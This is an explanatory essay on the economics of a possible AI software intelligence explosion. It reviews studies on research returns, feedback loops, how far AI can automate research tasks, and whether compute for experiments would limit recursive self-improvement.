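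The same finding has another explanation that is more favorable to an intelligence explosion. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning to train larger models. If their compute had stopped growing, they might have found different algorithms that made better use of the compute they had. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, and they lead to very different predictions about research on a fixed stock of chips.

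Past estimates also measure the returns to research by humans, and AIs may find different things. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects AI to find many easy improvements that people have missed, because it is persistent and can connect ideas from distant fields. That would raise returns, at least for a while. Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposite risk. People working with AI agents have often noticed that the agents' improvements to an algorithm soon shrink, perhaps because the agents quickly use up the kinds of gain they can find.

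### A graph of the feedback effects

The ratio r describes the returns to research effort, but not how much of that effort AI currently supplies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, July 2026, revised September 2026) combines the two. It represents AI development as a graph, with a point for each quantity and an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1 percent.

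In their baseline graph, two loops lead from algorithmic efficiency back to the speed at which efficiency improves. One is direct, since the algorithms that researchers already have make new ones easier or harder to find. The other is the core feedback loop, which has two steps because it runs through AI capability. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Adding the two loops together gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

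direct effect + (effect of capability on research speed × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.2 and the elasticities in the core loop are 0.5 and 1.2. The total is 0.2 + (0.5 × 1.2) = 0.8, so progress slows unless a laboratory adds people or compute. If more capable AI helped research more and the 0.5 rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.16 and progress would accelerate.

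To apply this to real data, the paper rearranges the condition into three terms:

r × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The paper sets r to 1, based on estimates that efficiency, staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute, which, judging by past models, adds about 4.5 points. This makes the response of capability to efficiency 6.5 in the units of the equation.

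The greatest uncertainty in the paper is how much a more capable model would speed up algorithmic progress. A note for METR by two of the paper's authors says that nobody knows this well. Laboratories could run a randomised trial of how much research their staff get done with models of different ability, but the paper cites no such trial.

The paper instead calculates how strong this link would have to be. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, the condition holds if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

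The paper then roughly estimates the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. This puts the strength of the whole loop at 0.56, a little over half of what it needs to be.

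That estimate could be too high or too low. The authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an exaggeration. But they also think each new point of capability now helps research more than earlier points did, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the latest models. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop could also weaken after it has started. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. Some software also has limited room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, for example, can get at most twice as fast. For reasons like these, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts," in which progress accelerates until the parts that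 AI cannot improve hold it back.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He argues that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the 0.56 that follows from the Anthropic survey.

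Counting research inputs other than people is enough to produce most of that difference. The survey asked staff about their own productivity, but laboratories also need compute for experiments. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people account for a third of research effort and become four times as productive, total effort rises only about 1.6-fold. The loop then has a strength of 0.19, about 5 times too weak. If people become only twice as productive, its strength is 0.09, nearly 11 times too weak.

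An estimate based on what laboratories spend on running AI models gives almost the same result. The paper's estimates imply that one extra ECI point is worth as much to a laboratory as running 16 to 35 percent more copies of its model. The benefit depends on the share of the research budget spent on running models, which no laboratory publishes. If that share is a tenth, the strength of the loop is again between 0.1 and 0.2.

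So Naam's figure is a reasonable reading of the model if AI still contributes only a modest part of research, but it is sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth. The table below keeps research input growing threefold a year and spreads the gain in research effort over the same 16 ECI points.

| Efficiency growth per year | Gain in research effort from AI | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
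| 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 0.09 |
| 3-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.19 |
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.39 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.18 |

The loop is twice as strong if efficiency growth is tenfold, the highest estimate in the paper, instead of threefold. Combined with the fourfold gain in productivity, this puts the loop above the threshold of 1. That combination is probably too generous, since staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their work is only part of research. With a 1.6-fold productivity gain, the loop is less than half as strong as it needs to be to reach the threshold, even with tenfold efficiency growth.

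Naam also argues that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating, but evidence from November 2026 counts against this. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. Because doubling research effort usually less than doubles the speed of progress, effort must have risen at least 1.8-fold, which is more than the low estimates of the loop allow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Even if METR is right, a considerable speedup from AI need not sustain itself.

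Naam's and Forethought's numbers differ more than their views of the evidence do, because their figures measure different things. Naam's figure describes the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. Eth and Davidson assume that AI already does all the research. In that case, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, the last two terms of the equation multiply to 1, and the strength of the loop is r. If r is 1.9, a loop with a strength of 0.2 today would reach 1.9 once AI did all the research. Naam could therefore be right that the present loop is far too weak for an explosion and still be wrong to expect none after full automation. If r is 0.8, however, even full automation would not produce an explosion.

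The loop may already be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If r is 1, the loop would become self-sustaining once about half of all research spending went to running AI models, using the more favourable estimate of what an ECI point is worth. Under the less favourable estimate, even spending the entire budget on running models would fall slightly short. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

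## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

People have to do the parts of research that AI cannot, and as AI speeds up the rest, those parts increasingly limit how fast the whole can go. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes nine weeks of writing code and running experiments, and one week of deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding and experiments 100 times as fast, the project takes a little under 1.1 weeks instead of ten, which is about nine times as fast. Making them a million times as fast saves less than another day.

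### A ceiling on research output

The example assumes that research needs coding and decisions in fixed proportions. In practice, a laboratory can partly make up for a shortage of one by doing more of the other. Researchers with too little time to choose experiments carefully could run more of them and keep whatever works. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, extra code doesn't help without more decisions. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra code helps, but a severe shortage of decisions still limits progress. If σ is 1 or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of decisions.

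When σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, however much AI labour a laboratory has. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and the human staff is fixed, the ceiling is this multiple of what the staff would produce alone:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If α = 0.9, people who used to cover all the tasks can concentrate on a tenth of them, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human work. With σ = 0, output can therefore rise at most tenfold. With σ = 0.61, unlimited AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work and can multiply output by another 37, so output can rise at most about 370-fold.

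| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | about 6 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 130,000 |

Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli, who derives this formula, takes a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and allows for values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling with 90 percent of tasks automated is above 700,000, which is effectively no limit.

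A laboratory would also need an enormous amount of AI labour to get near these figures. With α = 0.9 and σ = 0.61, AI labour equivalent to 10 times the human staff raises output 11-fold, 100 times raises it 68-fold, and 1,000 times raises it about 207-fold. Progress speeds up less than output because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, as in the earlier examples, a tenfold rise in output makes progress about 4 times as fast, and a 370-fold rise makes it about 35 times as fast.

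### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects that the standard model lets more researchers make up for any lack of ability. Under Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

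He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work one unit of compute yields on those tasks. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, so he still treats better work on a task as equivalent to more work on it, but he no longer treats research as a whole this way.

The model keeps Jones's equation but replaces the number of researchers with research output, which depends on the human staff, the stock of chips, σ, capability and efficiency. Tadepalli holds the staff and the chips fixed and lets capability and efficiency improve with the level of AI technology, A:

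share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

AI work per unit of compute = c·A^η

The exponent μ (mu) measures how quickly better technology shrinks the human share, and η (eta) measures how quickly it raises efficiency. The constant c sets the starting level. In this model an intelligence explosion happens only if two conditions both hold:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

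Efficiency returns are the r from earlier sections. Capability returns are how many times the ceiling on research output doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, the laboratory has a vast supply of AI labour for some tasks while people struggle to keep up with the rest. If capability improves quickly but efficiency does not, AI can do nearly everything, but the same chips run the same number of AI researchers, now spread over more tasks. Research output can never exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, so a laboratory with AI labour equivalent to ten times its staff can raise output at most 11-fold, even if AI can do every task.

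An explosion in this model can happen without full automation. People always keep some of the tasks, because A^(−μ) never reaches zero, and the explosion depends on how fast their share shrinks. With σ = 0.61, halving the human share raises the ceiling about sixfold, whether the share falls from 10 percent to 5 or from 1 percent to 0.5. If the share stopped shrinking, even at a very low level, the acceleration would eventually end.

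### Task length as a measure of automation

Researchers have no complete list of the tasks that make up AI research, and no record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates the automated share from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, so the automated share is the fraction of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

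To estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks, he uses 96 METR tasks that skilled people completed while being timed. For tasks longer than four hours, he fits a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), and estimates that k is 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then removes 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 percent, of the work that only people can do. If people had to do half the work today, one doubling would reduce that to about 20 percent and another to about 8 percent.

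The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, partly because of larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the improvement to better software, so each doubling would take about 285 days on a fixed stock of chips.

Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the estimate for projects of a week or a month is an extrapolation. When Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour instead, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling removes only about 30 percent of the remaining human work.

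He calculates the two returns by comparing these trends with the growth in research staff at leading laboratories, which he estimates at about 2.4-fold a year. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulated draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

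Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence. In 49 percent of the simulations, efficiency and capability were both high enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent.

The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that he chose, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable choices would change it. For example, his figure for efficiency growth averages four estimates, one of which is about a tenth of the others because it counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training. Leaving that one out would raise the central estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

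Tadepalli is more confident in his finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of draws. At his central estimate, reducing efficiency returns by about 6 percent would rule out an explosion. These results suggest that the tasks AI cannot do are a lesser obstacle, but this depends on σ and k. With σ = 0, capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.35. With k = 0.52 as well, they fall to about 0.5, and the human share shrinks too slowly for an explosion.

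The model also assumes that all its chips run AI researchers, so it leaves out the compute for training new systems and running experiments. Tadepalli calls compute for experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model may also underestimate progress, because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person could as just another gain in efficiency. Some forecasters expect this ability to drive an intelligence explosion.

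### Short tasks that AI does badly

The assumption that AI can do any task below a certain length is hard to defend. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and need little outside context. AI has become very good at this kind of work, even when it takes people a long time. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with answers the testers could verify. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of them on its own, for an average of under $3 each.

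AI models are worse than expert researchers at judging research proposals, and do little better than chance. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers had about six minutes for each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked that proposal 60 percent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

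Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the poor scores. Changing the order of the proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test could miss a modest improvement. Still, the results show no sign of the rapid progress that METR measures on longer tasks.

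The test also measures only agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. Before discussion, and without the filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Human judgement has a measurable advantage only in clearer cases, so a laboratory might lose less by replacing it than the gap between 60 and 77 percent suggests.

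### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects, of which choosing between proposals is only one part. The team took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. The original authors reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

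The two agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely matched those of the human authors. But they abandoned these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the research. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

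Better training or better supporting software could fix some of these failures, such as leaving part of the budget unused or exceeding a page limit. It is probably harder to train an agent to recognise when weak evidence has led it to drop a good idea, because someone first has to know that the idea was good.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the position they are known for on recursive self-improvement could influence their research. They recruited collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into an early approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the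 same failures.

Developers have released stronger models since then. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, points to the same weakness in turning a promising direction into a workable plan. Six models read research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models picked up the fields' topics and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that researchers later used. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success. The AI proposals with ideas that appeared in no human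 paper did worst. This counts against Dwarkesh Patel's expectation that AI will find many easy improvements that people have missed, although the experts only estimated how likely the ideas were to work and did not test them.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that gaps like these will keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is already transforming research and expects rapid gains in 2026. But he argues that an explosion requires a self-improvement loop that runs without people, makes each improvement larger than the last, and does not lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three requirements.

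Much of the friction arises because only narrow research can be automated. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a better score is not always more useful. Lambert says that over 90 percent of the difficulty of refining a model after its main training run is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at anything else. The best researchers can make many ideas work together. He remembers similar enthusiasm during his doctorate for AutoML, a set of techniques for designing models automatically, but it never changed his job.

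Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI could assign the tasks instead, but he expects it to have the same problem, since similar models tend to produce similar ideas. He thinks company politics will also slow research slightly, because people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips.

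If AI wasted half its work at every stage, progress would be slower but could still be exponential, so friction alone would not make it linear. Lambert's forecast depends more on his claim that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed to run experiments. If research output stops rising, Jones's equation gives slower than exponential growth whenever ideas get harder to find, and linear growth if β is 1. The case for linear progress becomes much weaker if AI acquires the intuition of those top researchers.

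### How fast the automated share is growing

These tests show what AI could do in 2026, and the list of tasks it can do is growing quickly. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. On Tadepalli's central estimates, better software alone removes about two thirds of the remaining human work each year. Kirgis and colleagues themselves list cases in which agents outperformed human experts at AI research tasks with a clear measure of success, including speeding up the training of small models and using a weak model to train a stronger one.

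The case for continued AI progress is convincing for work that a computer can grade. Progress in research judgement is much less clear, because nobody has millions of research proposals with reliable verdicts on which were worth pursuing to train AI on. If AI's judgement improves only slowly, the share of research done by humans could shrink rapidly at first and then level off.

AI might still speed up its own development enormously without good judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that progress on tasks that can be graded will be enough for an explosion, but they agree that progress has been rapid in one such area, making existing AI systems faster and more efficient. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, so AI may be best at the kind of research that would do most to bring an explosion closer.

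If 5 percent of research tasks can never be automated, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to at most 20 times the human-only level at σ = 0, and about 2,200 times at σ = 0.61. With λ = 0.6, progress could become between 6 and 100 times as fast before the tasks left to humans stopped it from accelerating further.

A laboratory could get closer to the higher figure if it can make up for its AI's poor judgement by trying more ideas. An AI that cannot tell which of a hundred proposals is best could test them all, if the laboratory has enough chips.

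## Computing power as a limit

Testing a hundred proposals takes about a hundred times as much compute as testing one. In a software intelligence explosion, a laboratory has only the chips it started with, and it needs them to train new models, run experiments, and run the AI researchers that plan the experiments and write the code.

More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which is the feedback loop in the standard model. Compute for training mainly affects how long each generation takes. The objection that compute will be a bottleneck concerns the compute needed for experiments. Researchers can rarely determine from theory alone whether an idea will work, so they have to test it. If a laboratory replaced 1,000 people with a million AI researchers and kept the same compute for experiments, each researcher would have a thousandth as much.

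AI researchers could use the compute they have more carefully, for instance by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. Sceptics reply that such savings run out. After that, each discovery would take more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find, and progress would slow.

### Labour and compute in one equation

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

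Y = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight γ (gamma) is the importance of compute relative to labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The earlier σ of 0.61 was for replacing human work with AI work, while this σ is for replacing compute with labour of any kind. When ρ is below 0, σ is below 1, and progress has a maximum speed however much labour is added.

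Suppose that compute stays at 1, the two weights are equal, and ρ is −0.2. The equation becomes

Y = [0.5 + 0.5·L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

With ten times the labour, L^(−0.2) is 0.631 and the bracket is 0.815, so progress is about 2.8 times as fast. With a thousand times the labour, the bracket is 0.626 and progress is about 10 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) falls towards zero and the bracket towards 0.5, so progress approaches 32 times its original speed.

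| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The bottom three rows of the table are almost the same with ten times the labour but very different with unlimited labour. Even a large increase in a laboratory's staff would therefore provide little evidence about which row is right. The table leaves out duplicated work, which would lower the maximum of 32 to 8 if λ = 0.6.

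### The argument from other industries

Nobody had measured ρ for AI research when researchers at Epoch AI raised this objection, so they used an estimate from American manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval had estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in that sector is about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. If AI research is similar, unlimited labour could speed up progress only about sixfold. Epoch concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

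Tom Davidson reconstructs this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he is not sure how Epoch reached its figure of ten. Other economic estimates of ρ that he has heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed between 2 and 100 times today's. That speed would not last, because ideas get harder to find.

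Davidson doubts that factories reveal much about AI research. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would raise it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Because the data cover such a narrow range, the estimates could be too high or too low, but the effect of smarter researchers suggests that they are too low.

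Estimates over longer periods also tend to find that labour replaces capital more easily. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms with a sudden surplus of labour cannot use it well at first, but later invent production methods that suit it. This adjustment can take years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. In the extreme case, they could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment, though he does not suggest this as a practical method, and it would take far more compute than the experiment.

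### Experiments get cheaper too

A more damaging reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When an algorithm becomes ten times as efficient, a laboratory can use the same chips to run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments with models of a given capability. Multiplying both inputs to the production function by ten multiplies the output by ten, whatever the value of ρ. Research would then go ten times as fast instead of 2.8 times, and there would be no maximum speed.

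Sceptics can answer that the important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, using perhaps 1 percent of a laboratory's compute each. Efficiency does not help with these, because a laboratory can never run more than a hundred of them at a time. Davidson responds that the number of these near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over the preceding ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of compute. If such experiments were a true bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. But laboratories also hired many more researchers in those years, so the record is also consistent with a moderate bottleneck that the extra researchers partly offset.

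Davidson also asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today with the present stock of chips. They could optimise every part of the software, learn more from small experiments and come up with much better ideas. He finds it implausible that the maximum is less than 10 times the current speed, and doubts that it is less than 30 times, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He formed this judgement partly by talking to AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could argue for a lower maximum.

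His remaining reply is that a laboratory may have several ways to improve its AI, such as building better tools around a model or having the model generate its own training data. The production function assumes that research is limited by its scarcest input. But if a laboratory can choose among several routes, a shortage of compute stops progress only if it limits all of them.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a large software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year, without more hardware. He thinks any bottleneck would probably matter little in the early stages. Even within his preferred range for ρ, though, the exact value makes a difference fairly early. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is already three times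 slower at ρ = −0.2 than at ρ = 0, and with 100,000 times the labour it is about 16 times slower.

### What four laboratories bought

Laboratories' spending provides some direct evidence of how easily chips can replace people in research. If the price of compute falls relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily make this substitution will spend a growing share of its research budget on chips. If it instead needs chips and people in fixed proportions, it will keep buying them in those proportions, so the share it spends on chips will fall.

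In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used this reasoning to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the production function, which differ in what they assume research needs besides labour.

| Input besides labour | Its price relative to wages | Estimated σ | Meaning |
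|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | fell | 2.58 | labour easily replaces compute |
| Near-frontier experiments | rose | −0.10 | labour cannot replace experiments |

A σ below 0 is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean fixed proportions.

The opposite answers come from pricing the same purchases in two ways. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and laboratories spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, as they would if it could replace people. But an experiment near the size of the latest model became more expensive, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If laboratories were really buying experiments, they spent a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising, as companies do when they cannot manage without it.

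The two answers lead to very different forecasts. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that r be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, adding labour can still raise research effort without limit, but by less than if compute grew too, so r has to be above 2 if labour and compute have equal weights. If σ is below 1, research effort has a maximum, however much labour is added. An explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible.

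These conditions assume that more efficient algorithms do not reduce the compute that experiments need. If labour and compute are the inputs, Davidson's reply applies, and an explosion may be possible even with σ below 1. The reply does not apply if the input is near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms raise the effective size of the experiment and of the frontier model by the same factor. A laboratory could avoid this limit for a while by keeping its best model at a fixed level of capability and training it with less and less compute. Its AI researchers would then need less compute, but they would not become more intelligent.

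Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt each version. If compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. For the version with near-frontier experiments, they have no separate figures for research compute, so they assume that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They also use that ratio as the number of near-frontier experiments, so in effect they assume that the number never changed. They warn that this version's estimate of σ could therefore be badly wrong.

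With so few observations, neither number deserves much weight, but the disagreement about compute comes down to whether researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Laboratories could help settle this by publishing how they divide their compute among its uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for tracking AI development, one of which is how compute is allocated.

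### From small experiments to large models

Researchers can often learn about large models from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu include this ratio in their model, but a constant ratio does not remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to use smaller and smaller tests to predict how large models will behave.

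This is difficult because some of the most valuable ideas help large models most. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, describes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM as growing with model size. A laboratory that compared the two only at a very small scale could have missed most of the benefit. If it had compared them at several small sizes, it might still have noticed the advantage growing and could then have extrapolated to larger models.

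Ideas like this may also have inflated estimates of r. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations, and one in 2026 with better algorithms and 3 × 10^25 operations. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain exists only because the company also tripled its compute. If it had used the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the old ones might have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times.

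With these numbers, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, below the threshold. Davidson expects the real correction to be much smaller, because he guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. Even a small correction matters if r is as close to 1 as in Tadepalli's central estimate. Davidson wants companies to publish the comparison at equal compute, because outsiders cannot work it out.

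### Algorithms and chips at Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than larger training runs to the recent growth in AI capabilities. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. By comparison, Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

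Some of the gains came after the initial training on text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports, based on Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text at the end of that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Anthropic had improved them through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

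Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a laboratory can train fairly small models and still use a great deal of compute to find out how to train them. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that presumably pays for serving customers. Still, Anthropic's supply of compute was growing very fast while it developed the algorithms behind Claude's progress, so that progress does not show how quickly the company could have improved its models with a fixed stock of chips.

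Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar point about METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI quadruples research labour, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, or four times as fast if the laboratory also quadruples its research compute. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for researchers who have become more productive. If Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He infers this expansion from Anthropic's incentives, so the correction is plausible but not measured.

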